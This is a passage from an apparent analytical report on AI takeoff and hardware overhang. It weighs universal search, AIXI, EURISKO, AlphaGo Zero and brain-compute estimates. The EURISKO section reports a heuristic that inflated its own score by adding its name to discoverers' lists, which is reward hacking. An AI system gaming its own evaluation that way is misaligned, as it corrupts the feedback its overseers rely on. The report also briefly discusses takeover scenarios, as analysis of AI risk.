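The 10,000 GPUs in the first section's example do 10^18 steps a second, if one step counts as one FLOP. At that speed, a program that needs 10^6 steps would run in a trillionth of a second. If that program solves the problem, is 40 bits long, and has an answer that takes almost no time to check, the search takes about 2^40 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 steps, or roughly one second. If the program is 100 bits long, the search takes about 1.3 × 10^36 steps.

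| Length of the program | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 13 days |
| 80 bits | about 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 4 × 10^10 years |

The last figure is nearly three times the age of the universe, yet a 100-bit program has room for only about twelve characters of text. Even if the brain's learning rules take up only one megabyte of the genome, they are 8 million bits long.

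Even a very large hardware overhang helps blind search very little. Each doubling of the machine's speed lets the search find programs one bit longer in the same time, so a thousand times the hardware adds 10 bits. A million times the hardware adds 20, which would let the search find 80-bit programs in the 13 days it used to need for 60-bit ones.

### What prior knowledge is worth

Levin search gives short programs more time because it uses no other information about them. Information about which programs are likely to work can make the search faster. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a version that starts from any probability distribution over programs and gives each program a share of time equal to its probability *P*. Finding a program then takes roughly its running and checking time divided by *P*.

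Any hint that doubles the probability of the right program therefore halves the time needed to find it. Information theorists would call such a hint one bit of knowledge. Sixty bits would make the 100-bit program in the example as quick to find as a 40-bit one, cutting the search from 40 billion years to a second. A good heuristic also shortens the search, by moving time from hopeless candidates to promising ones. A bad heuristic lengthens it, because the probabilities must add up to one and raising some lowers others. If a heuristic halves the right program's probability, the search takes twice as long.

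Knowledge can also be built into the programming language. A method that takes 100 bits to write in one language might take 40 in another with the right instructions built in. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, this difference is part of the fixed number of bits that theorists usually ignore. In a search, it can be the difference between a second and the age of the universe, and someone has to know which instructions to build in. Evolution and self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, can supply such knowledge, but they are also searches that need a lot of computation.

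Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) to let a universal search acquire knowledge from the problems it solves. OOPS works through a sequence of problems and stores each solution permanently. On each new problem, it spends half its time on programs that extend its latest solution and half on programs that start from scratch. Both kinds can call earlier solutions, or copy and edit them. A program can also change the probabilities of its own possible continuations while it runs, so experience can alter how the search proceeds.

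In the main experiment, OOPS first learned to write strings of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on an ordinary personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Schmidhuber ran the program on puzzles with up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. He reported that earlier learning systems and planners tended to fail on much smaller versions.

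This was a success for a universal method on commodity hardware, but Schmidhuber had given the system a lot of help. Its language included instructions for recursion, loops, arithmetic and moves specific to the task. The first task also taught it recursion, which is the key to the second. Each of these choices reduced the number of bits the search had to find. The experiment is good evidence that a search can reuse what it has learned, but weak evidence that it could progress from simple puzzles to science without someone arranging the steps well.

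### The fastest algorithm for everything

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how to remove the factor 2^l in Levin search. For any problem with a precise mathematical specification, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough inputs than the fastest program that provably solves the problem.

The algorithm runs three processes side by side. One gets 10 per cent of the machine's time and lists every possible mathematical proof in order of length. Whenever it comes to a proof that some program solves the problem within some time limit, it adds the program to a list. The second process also gets 10 per cent, and works out how long each listed program would need on the input at hand. The third gets the remaining 80 per cent and runs whichever program currently has the best limit. The result is

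total time ≤ 5·t(x) + d·(time to compute t(x)) + c

where *t(x)* is the proven time limit of the best program on input *x*, and *d* and *c* don't depend on the input.

Hutter illustrates this with multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes only about n^2.81, multiplied by a constant. Hutter did not know whether any method takes about n^2·log n steps. If one exists and can be proved to work, his algorithm would take at most five times as long on large enough tables, even if nobody had discovered that method.

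The problem is the size of the constants. Hutter calculates that *c* is about 40·2^(L+1), multiplied by a term that grows with the square of *L*, where *L* is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof is shorter than many sentences in this report, but it makes *c* more than 10^300 steps, which would take over 10^282 seconds at 10^18 steps a second. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about theories that ignore constants.

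The overhead *c* arises only once, because an algorithm used repeatedly on the same kind of problem can save its progress through the proofs. In the terms of the first section, its training compute is absurdly high, but its running compute could afterwards be low. Hutter suggested that a good theorem prover could shrink the constants by replacing the blind listing of proofs. But a good theorem prover relies on heuristics about which steps are worth trying, so this is another way of using knowledge to gain speed. His algorithm also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, such as running a company or writing a readable novel.

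### From AIXI to a working program

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, chooses actions as well as making predictions. It considers every sequence of actions it could take and observations it could receive, up to some number of steps ahead. It uses Solomonoff induction to estimate how likely each future is, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Even if prediction took no computation, planning would still take far too much. If an agent has 4 possible actions and can receive 16 different observations, each step ahead multiplies the number of possible futures by 64. Looking 10 steps ahead gives about 10^18 futures, which the machine in the example could go through in a second if each took one computing step. Looking 20 steps ahead would take it about 40 billion years.

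*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers every program of at most *l* bits and lets each run for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl accepts a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates this reward. It then takes the action proposed by the accepted program with the highest estimate.

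AIXItl needs about t·2^l steps per decision. With *t* at 10^6 and *l* at 100, each decision would take the example machine 40 billion years. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* shows that checking the proofs during set-up takes additional time, exponential in the length of the longest proof allowed. Levin search does its exponential computation once, to find a program, but AIXItl repeats its own for every decision. No overhang could make an agent like this useful, because even running it after set-up requires an infeasible amount of compute.

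Veness and his co-authors were the first to turn AIXI into a practical program, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing the two parts that are impossible to run. The program predicts with context tree weighting instead of Solomonoff induction, averaging over a large set of simple models that each predict the next bit from the most recent ones. To plan, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more time on those that look good, rather than examining every future. The same program learned several small games without being given the rules, including a version of Pac-Man that shows the player only part of the maze.

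The replacement parts also limit what the agent can learn. Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of models will predict well if it contains a good model of the environment, so an agent that keeps predicting badly has no good model to choose from. Context tree weighting has trouble connecting events separated by a lot of irrelevant data, because its models depend mainly on recent bits. Plain tree search tries each action at least once, which is hopeless for a robot with millions of possible movements. More hardware would allow longer contexts and more samples, but both problems grow exponentially. People extending AIXI also found that they needed to tell it something about the world. The system in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets designers add background knowledge as logical statements about the environment.

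### Two theorems against a perfect learner

Some theorems appear to rule out a simple general learner, whatever hardware it has. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, Legg (2018) proved that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. "Learn" here means only that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however much data and computation that takes.

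The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. If it predicts that the first bit will be 0, for example, the first bit is 1. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore gets every bit of some simple sequence wrong, and a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity can't be simple.

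The rest of Legg's paper shows why this result doesn't refute premise 1. Simple predictors can learn many sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a predictor that waits for a pattern to repeat can learn an endlessly repeating random string of any length. Legg also describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The only sequences that need a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so they matter little to a learner in the real world.

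But the small predictor is extremely slow. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. Predicting the 51st bit of a sequence would take about 2^102 steps, or roughly 160,000 years on the example machine. Legg thus does not refute premise 1, and his simple learner is another example that counts against premise 2.

He also shows that above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He therefore expects researchers to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which takes compute. But the theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to the limit, and a useful learner doesn't need to do that.

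David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. In the simplest version, each example has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees the correct labels for some examples and must guess the rest. Every possible way of labelling the rest is equally likely, so each unseen label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of what the learner has seen. Every method is therefore right half the time on average, and none is better than another.

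This is correct, but it describes a world without regularities. If all long strings are equally likely, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Almost everything would be noise, and nobody could predict the future from past experience. The actual world is full of patterns with short descriptions, such as the laws of motion. There, the theorems imply only that a learner needs some bias that suits its surroundings. They give no reason to think the bias must be complicated or differ from task to task, and a preference for short programs is both simple and very general.

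Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes a learner that takes *n* examples, trains the first log *n* possible learning programs on 99 per cent of them, and keeps the result that does best on the remaining 1 per cent. With enough data it does about as well as any learning algorithm that keeps to the same time limit, including ones nobody has invented. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that for any fixed amount of data there is some source on which the learner does badly. Nakkiran instead fixes the source and lets the amount of data grow.

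Nakkiran's learner avoids the exponential running time of Levin search, but it needs an impossible amount of data. To include learning programs as long as 10 bits, it would need more than 10^300 examples. Nakkiran calls it a theoretical curiosity.

### Does computational complexity limit AI?

Some critics of fast takeoff argue that the problems themselves are too hard, so even a well-designed AI would soon run out of compute. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A standard example of an NP-hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

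Many AI tasks are NP-hard in their general form, including some kinds of planning and the training of neural networks. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay in favour of gradual takeoff, argued that more hardware would therefore bring little extra ability. In the worst case, doubling the hardware might let a program plan a route through 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. Another commenter objected that a machine twice as fast still solves the old problem in half the time. Both are right, because extra hardware can multiply the work that a human-level AI does even if it hardly extends the range of problems the AI can solve. But speed has limits too, and the first commenter added that a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would not be a superhuman intelligence.

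The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to self-improvement. He pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when chemists began simulating molecules in the 1950s, yet the simulations are still hard. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of 2. Naam based the squared relationship on an analogy with chemistry, though, and had no measurements of how hard minds are to design.

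The most thorough reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, who quotes Naam at length. Proofs of NP-hardness usually concern the worst possible cases and exact answers, but people rarely need to solve the worst cases or find exact answers. Programs have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found one through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Engineers routinely use programs that solve logical puzzles with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-hard.

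A designer can often change the problem too. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if someone paints white lines on the floor. Gwern also criticizes a similar argument by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who held that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs. Myhrvold named chess and Go as games in which AI had already beaten humans, but both are hard in this technical sense.

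Humans face the same limits. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could take over without solving NP-hard problems efficiently. They would only need better heuristics than ours, which are imperfect. This seems decisive against the claim that complexity theory caps AI near the human level, since no theorem places humans at the limit of what computers can do.

It supports premise 2 much less. The programs that plan routes through a million cities show that good heuristics can make hard problems manageable, but they rely on methods that specialists developed over decades for that one problem. A newly discovered general algorithm would have to find its own heuristics, or learn them from people, in every field where it was supposed to become superhuman. Gwern's reply is mostly about what an AI could do once it had good heuristics, and includes no calculation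 of how much compute it would take to get them.

### What this means for premises 1 and 2

The shortest universal algorithms contain no knowledge, which makes them both short and slow. Their existence therefore does little to support the overhang argument. None of these theorems proves that an algorithm can be both simple and practical, or rules it out.

On premise 2, the 2^l in Levin search comes from one particular method, and other learners can avoid it. Levin search needs so many tries because each failure shows only that one more program doesn't work. Guessing a 100-bit password is similar, since a guess with 99 correct bits is rejected like any other wrong guess. If each bit could be checked separately, finding the password would take at most 200 tries. Many real problems give this kind of partial feedback. For example, a slightly better theory makes slightly better predictions, so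 a learner can improve it in small steps.

Neural networks depend on this. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits, so finding one particular set of values by blind search would take about two to the power of 2.8 trillion tries. OpenAI trained the model with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the example machine could do in under four days, and developers have since trained much larger models in the same way. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because a great many other sets of values would have worked equally well, but it still shows that a general learning method can avoid the exponential running time of blind search.

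GPT-3 also benefited from a great deal of searching that people had already done, because the writing it learned from contained the results. How much compute a new algorithm could save by using the same text depends on how much of the knowledge it needs is in the text and how efficiently it can extract that knowledge. Theorems about universal search can't settle either question.

The brain is evidence that efficient general learning is possible, but its starting design came from a long evolutionary search. If that design is short enough for researchers to work out and write down, they could get its benefits without repeating the search, and premise 2 could still be true. But they will have to repeat part of the search if much of the design's value lies in details that they can discover only by trial and error.

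## What finding good heuristics has cost in practice

The objection that search takes a lot of compute could refer to any of three stages. Researchers use compute for discovery, the trial and error that leads to a new learning algorithm, and for training, when the algorithm learns good heuristics from data or practice. Users of the trained system then need compute for run-time search, the work it does on each new problem before it gives an answer.

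Only training and run-time search use up the surplus in a compute overhang. The compute used to discover the algorithm doesn't count against it, because nobody has to repeat the search to use the result. Suppose researchers run 10^27 FLOP of failed experiments, which would keep the 10,000 GPUs of the earlier example busy for about 32 years. If the resulting algorithm trains in 10^22 FLOP, the same machines can train it in under three hours. If each copy then runs on 10^12 FLOP/s, a million copies can start work the same day. If hardware got cheaper during the search, the delay made the surplus larger. A long, compute-intensive search is therefore one way for premise 4 to come true, so this version of the objection supports the overhang argument.

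An algorithm that took little compute to discover still leaves little surplus hardware if each copy needs a whole data centre to run. But the compute needed for discovery affects who can find the algorithm. Only an organisation with many machines can run many large experiments, so an outsider is less likely to make a discovery that requires them. If discovery takes too much compute, nobody makes it.

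Training and run-time search can partly replace each other, because a heuristic learned once saves searching later. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, illustrates this with Dendral, a program begun in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms were geometrically possible. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to about 14.7 million, and basic chemistry and heuristics for reading a mass spectrometer cut them to about 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance readings then left a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum remark that a blind search would have needed 43 million processors to get the same speed-up. This comparison slightly overstates the heuristics' benefit, since the resonance readings were also new evidence about the molecule. Getting the rules also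 took Dendral's makers little work, because they could ask chemists who had already learned them.

### What evolution spent, and what automatic search spends now

In her 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the evolutionary search that produced the human brain took about 10^41 FLOP. She multiplied the time that animals with nervous systems have existed, roughly 10^16 seconds (several hundred million years), by the combined compute of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, 10^25 FLOP/s. The example machine would need about 3 × 10^15 years to do that much computation.

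Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drawing on his 2012 paper with Carl Shulman, gives a much wider range. It estimates that simulating a billion years of neural evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Cotra's figure falls inside this range, but the range spans thirteen orders of magnitude, which mostly reflects how little anyone knows about how detailed such a simulation would need to be.

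Engineers have good reasons to expect to need much less compute than evolution did. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence, and most of the nervous systems in the estimate belonged to worms and insects whose lineages never came near it. An animal has to survive for weeks or years before selection can act on it, whereas an engineer can stop a bad experiment after a minute. Engineers can also work out which changes would improve a design, and they can study existing brains.

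A small experiment shows how much guidance can help. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 report on the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky and Hanson later argued about, describes simulated animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. When the mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. Lenat then had the program track which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and make those changes together. A single generation could now produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, and the animals improved rapidly. But they were only short lists of traits, so the experiment doesn't show how much guidance would help in designing a mind.

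Shulman and Bostrom's paper mainly discusses a reason to suspect that the real cost is higher than these estimates. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone on them to do the calculation. Even if evolution succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, the people there will see a single successful run, and they can't infer anything about the failures from its cost. The objection is weaker if several of the steps towards intelligence happened independently in different lineages on Earth, as seems to be true of the abilities of crows and octopuses.

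Evolution's computation went into discovering a learning algorithm. If researchers find an equivalent algorithm with less computation, the amount evolution used will not affect how much is needed to run it.

Computers now do some of this searching themselves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and the system tests each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. It also wrote a short scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals from the language models, where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, but testing one proposal could take around 100 hours of computing. The scheduling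 rule is a very small example of what the overhang argument needs, a method that takes a lot of trial and error to find but almost no computing to run.

In October 2025 another DeepMind group, led by Junhyuk Oh, published a closer analogue of a new learning algorithm in *Nature*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results, and people have normally designed the rule that turns rewards into changes in the agent. Oh's group instead trained a separate neural network to produce that rule, using the experience of many agents playing Atari games and adjusting the rule so that they learned faster. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on the standard set of 57 Atari games, and also did well on games not used to develop it. The search used 1,024 chip cores for 64 hours. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's training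 compute.

So automatic discovery can be done with a modest amount of compute. But AlphaEvolve started from language models that had taken far more compute to train, and both systems worked on problems where a computer could score every attempt. Nobody has a quick test for whether a half-finished idea will lead to general intelligence. The new reinforcement learning rule improved how agents learn from reward, but they still needed a great deal of practice.

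### EURISKO on a personal computer

People who think a small program could bootstrap itself to high ability often cite EURISKO, so it matters what the program required in practice. It stored each concept as a record with named slots, including one for how useful the concept had been, from 0 to 1,000. Its heuristics were records of the same kind, so it could modify them.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. Each ship has about 50 design parameters with around ten values each, giving some 10^50 possible designs. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and started the program with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, and looked for a general rule that would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules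 against records of past battles and used the ones that passed to guide its next changes.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles, which covered an extremely small sample of the possible fleets. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It won the 1981 national tournament against players who mostly brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each. One of EURISKO's more useful heuristics was to choose values just short of extreme.

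Lenat reports that the work had taken 1,300 hours of processor time by 1983 on a Xerox 1100, a personal computer built for the programming language Lisp. The often repeated figure of about 500 hours comes from an earlier stage of the project. If the machine ran a million instructions per second, which Moravec thought typical for AI programs of the period, it executed about 5 × 10^12 instructions in total. At one FLOP per instruction, a single GPU in the running example could do the same work in a twentieth of a second.

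The heuristics were also useful after the task changed. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes EURISKO had used, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. A week would not have been enough the first time, but many of the general heuristics still applied, so most of the training didn't have to be repeated. The program designed a very different fleet, fast and completely unarmoured, that won again.

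But the machine hours don't include Lenat's own work, which was substantial. After every 12 hours or so of running, he went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and the program 40, and thought neither could have won alone. Some of the mistakes he caught would have wasted an enormous amount of the program's time. One heuristic reached a score of nearly 1,000 by looking for valuable new discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat eventually had to put part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

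The victories also came from exploiting the rulebook. In Traveller, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. This clever trick has no application to real ships.

Other fields yielded less. About 500 hours on elementary mathematics produced a thousand new concepts. Of these, 200 seemed interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to the subject. A search for new three-dimensional chip components took about ten times as long as the fleet design, and roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat remarked that at a rate of one in a billion, the task would have been beyond the computers of the 1980s.

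Today's computers could manage such a search. One in a billion is two million times rarer than one in 500, so the search might take about 7 × 10^19 instructions. The 10,000 GPUs could run these in a little over a minute if candidates were as quick to test. A shortage of compute was not what held EURISKO back, since programs like it are still limited even though hardware has long been cheap.

Lenat explained what went wrong differently, and his explanation changed over time. It began with AM, EURISKO's predecessor, which rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers from a few ideas about sets. According to Johnson, 62.5 per cent of AM's new concepts were good at first, but after about 200 discoveries the share fell below 10 per cent. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown recall the first diagnosis, that AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, which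 EURISKO was meant to fix.

By 1983 Lenat thought AM's early success had been partly luck. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a random change to a definition often gives another sensible definition. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, random changes mostly broke them. Heuristics written in Lisp were often even longer, and EURISKO started to produce good ones only after Lenat split heuristics into many small slots and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. A large part of the search was therefore for a language in which good ideas are short, and people did most of that work.

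The 1983 report describes EURISKO as still improving. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that programs, including EURISKO, learn slowly because they know too little, which was also the reasoning behind Cyc. He estimated that EURISKO knew only a minute fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He expected Cyc to learn mostly on its own from about 1994. It did not, which counts against Cyc as a solution, but he may still have been right about why programs learn slowly.

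Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, treats the two programs as part of a pattern. Over half a century, attempts at open-ended learning had stopped progressing at a low level, and genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, had stalled in the same way. Hall doesn't think this proves that all such systems must stall. If they must, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, since it also builds more complicated structures out of simpler ones. He infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might copy it. But he doesn't identify the technique, and evolution could instead have got past each obstacle by running more trials than any program has.

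EURISKO is therefore poor evidence of how much compute finding good heuristics takes. It used almost no compute because a person supplied the concepts, the representation and much of the judgement. GPT-3 later acquired broad knowledge without that help, and its training took some 60 billion times as many operations as all of EURISKO's work on Traveller.

### Self-play and the price of practice

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go without human games to imitate or people filtering the moves it considered. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The network then learns to predict the results of the search, which improves its estimates and therefore the next search.

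AlphaGo Zero's training compute can be worked out from its published design. The largest version has about 80 main layers of 590,000 weights each, applied at all 361 points of the board, so evaluating one position takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The program evaluated around 1,600 positions before each move and played 29 million games against itself. At some 200 moves a game, the total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as GPT-3's training compute.

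Using the trained program takes very little compute compared with training it. One GPU in the running example could evaluate about 3,000 positions per second, or make a move every half second while searching as thoroughly as in training. Training would occupy all 10,000 GPUs for nearly four days, after which they could play 10,000 opponents at once.

The trained network still needed search to play its best. DeepMind rated it at 3,055 Elo when it chose moves without looking ahead, slightly below an earlier program that had beaten the European champion. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. A gap of more than 2,000 points means the weaker player would almost never win a game. The five seconds allowed for roughly 10,000 evaluations, so without search the same hardware could have run thousands of times as many copies at the weaker level of play.

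A later DeepMind experiment with chess went further towards replacing search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level, though Stockfish, a conventional chess program that relies heavily on search, still played better. The network had learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce. The search was therefore done once, to prepare the training data, rather than during every game.

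Training a program to play a given game also takes less compute once people know what works. In 2019 the programmer David Wu trained KataGo to play Go better than a leading open copy of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the saving came from general improvements and some from built-in knowledge of Go, which a universal learner wouldn't have.

### Paying again for every answer

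Since late 2024, developers of language models have increasingly relied on a looser kind of run-time search. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, where it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming.

This training improves the model's reasoning at a given length, but most of the early gain came from teaching it to make good use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison, a reasoning model used about thirty times as much text per problem as the model it was trained from. The extra training probably added only about 1 per cent to the total training compute, but each answer takes about thirty times as much compute, so the same hardware can answer only about a thirtieth as many questions.

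Charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models allow a rough comparison between using compute for reinforcement learning and using it for reasoning at run time. On a demanding American mathematics exam for school students, a hundredfold increase in o1's run-time compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Raising the score from 26 to 88 per cent by training took about 10,000 times as much compute. On these figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as three times as much reasoning at run time.

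That was still a good trade-off when reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. If going from o1 to o3 raised reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of the original training compute to 10 per cent, total training compute grew by less than a tenth, and the benefit was similar to tripling the length of every answer. The trade-off gets worse as the share grows. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used as much compute as all the earlier training. From that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

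A likely reason for the poor return is that the model learns little from each attempt. Predicting text gives a model a correction at every word, while a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning and learns only whether the answer was right gets very little information from the same computation. This is a milder form of the password problem, because training has nothing to reward unless the chain of thought is already right fairly often.

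These numbers are very uncertain. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes of its o1 charts, so the comparison assumes that both charts cover about a hundredfold range. Most of the data concern one company and one kind of exam, and progress on any exam slows as scores approach 100 per cent. Leading models also kept improving through 2026, so inefficient reinforcement learning has not so far caused a general slowdown. The charts hold the training method roughly fixed, but developers can improve the method as well as add compute.

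The need for very large amounts of compute at run time has also tended to be temporary. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to require fresh reasoning, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute. Later models beat both scores at a small fraction of the cost. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into a formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini read the new problems in English and solved five of the six within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. The company didn't publish the compute used for either result, and the later system could have done a lot of computation in parallel in that time, so the results show a large reduction in time but only suggest one in compute.

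Learned heuristics have replaced most of the search where a system meets many similar problems and gets feedback on its answers. Examples include grandmaster chess, school mathematics contests, and identifying molecules once chemists had written down their rules. Systems still need search when the aim is to do better than everything their heuristics came from. The strongest Go programs still look ahead, and AlphaEvolve had to try thousands of programs to find an algorithm that used one fewer multiplication.

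The better heuristics carry over from one field to another, the fewer fields a new general algorithm would have to practise separately. Lenat gave EURISKO the most general problem-solving methods, such as making a series of small improvements, but few of them ever produced a useful result. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that only a small part of what experts know can be made general without losing most of its power. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used one learning algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each. On 5,000 specialised chips, training took nine hours for chess, twelve hours for the Japanese game shogi and thirteen days for Go. Language models share much more between subjects, because they learn all of them in one run from text people had already written. An algorithm that could do the same with far less compute would leave a large surplus of compute,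 but one that had to practise each subject separately could use up that surplus before it had learned many of them.

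## How much compute a human-level learner would need

Nobody can measure how much compute an undiscovered algorithm would need, so most attempts to test premise 2 start from the human brain, the one known system that can learn everything people learn. If researchers knew how much compute it takes to match what the brain does, they would know an amount that is enough for human-level ability, though a better design might need less.

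### Counting the brain's signals

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, which branches to reach synapses on many other neurons. When the spike arrives at a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength, which changes with experience. A program can represent each arrival with about one arithmetic operation, by adding the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron.

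Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and built his main estimate on this unit:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike

The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thought the average neuron probably spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Together, the synapses would then receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. One FLOP per spike received covers the simplest models, and he allowed up to 100 in case the receiving neuron processes the signal in a more complicated way. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought this would probably also cover the computation that determines when neurons fire and the changes in synapses that store what a person learns.

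Carlsmith checked the range in other ways. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, which is roughly as fast as people can recognise them. If this is like the work of 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and fully matching human performance would take 100 times the compute, the whole brain would need between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. He called his estimates for those two adjustments "very made-up". Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gave between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Physics also suggests a ceiling, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, though its operations may not erase bits as a computer's do.

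He judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

Other people who counted spikes and synapses reached figures between 10^12 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The figures differ mostly because people assumed different numbers of synapses and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, since they all used the same method. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating the brain molecule by molecule would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Almost nobody thinks human-level ability depends on that much detail, but neuroscientists don't know how much they can leave out. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations.

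### One gaming computer

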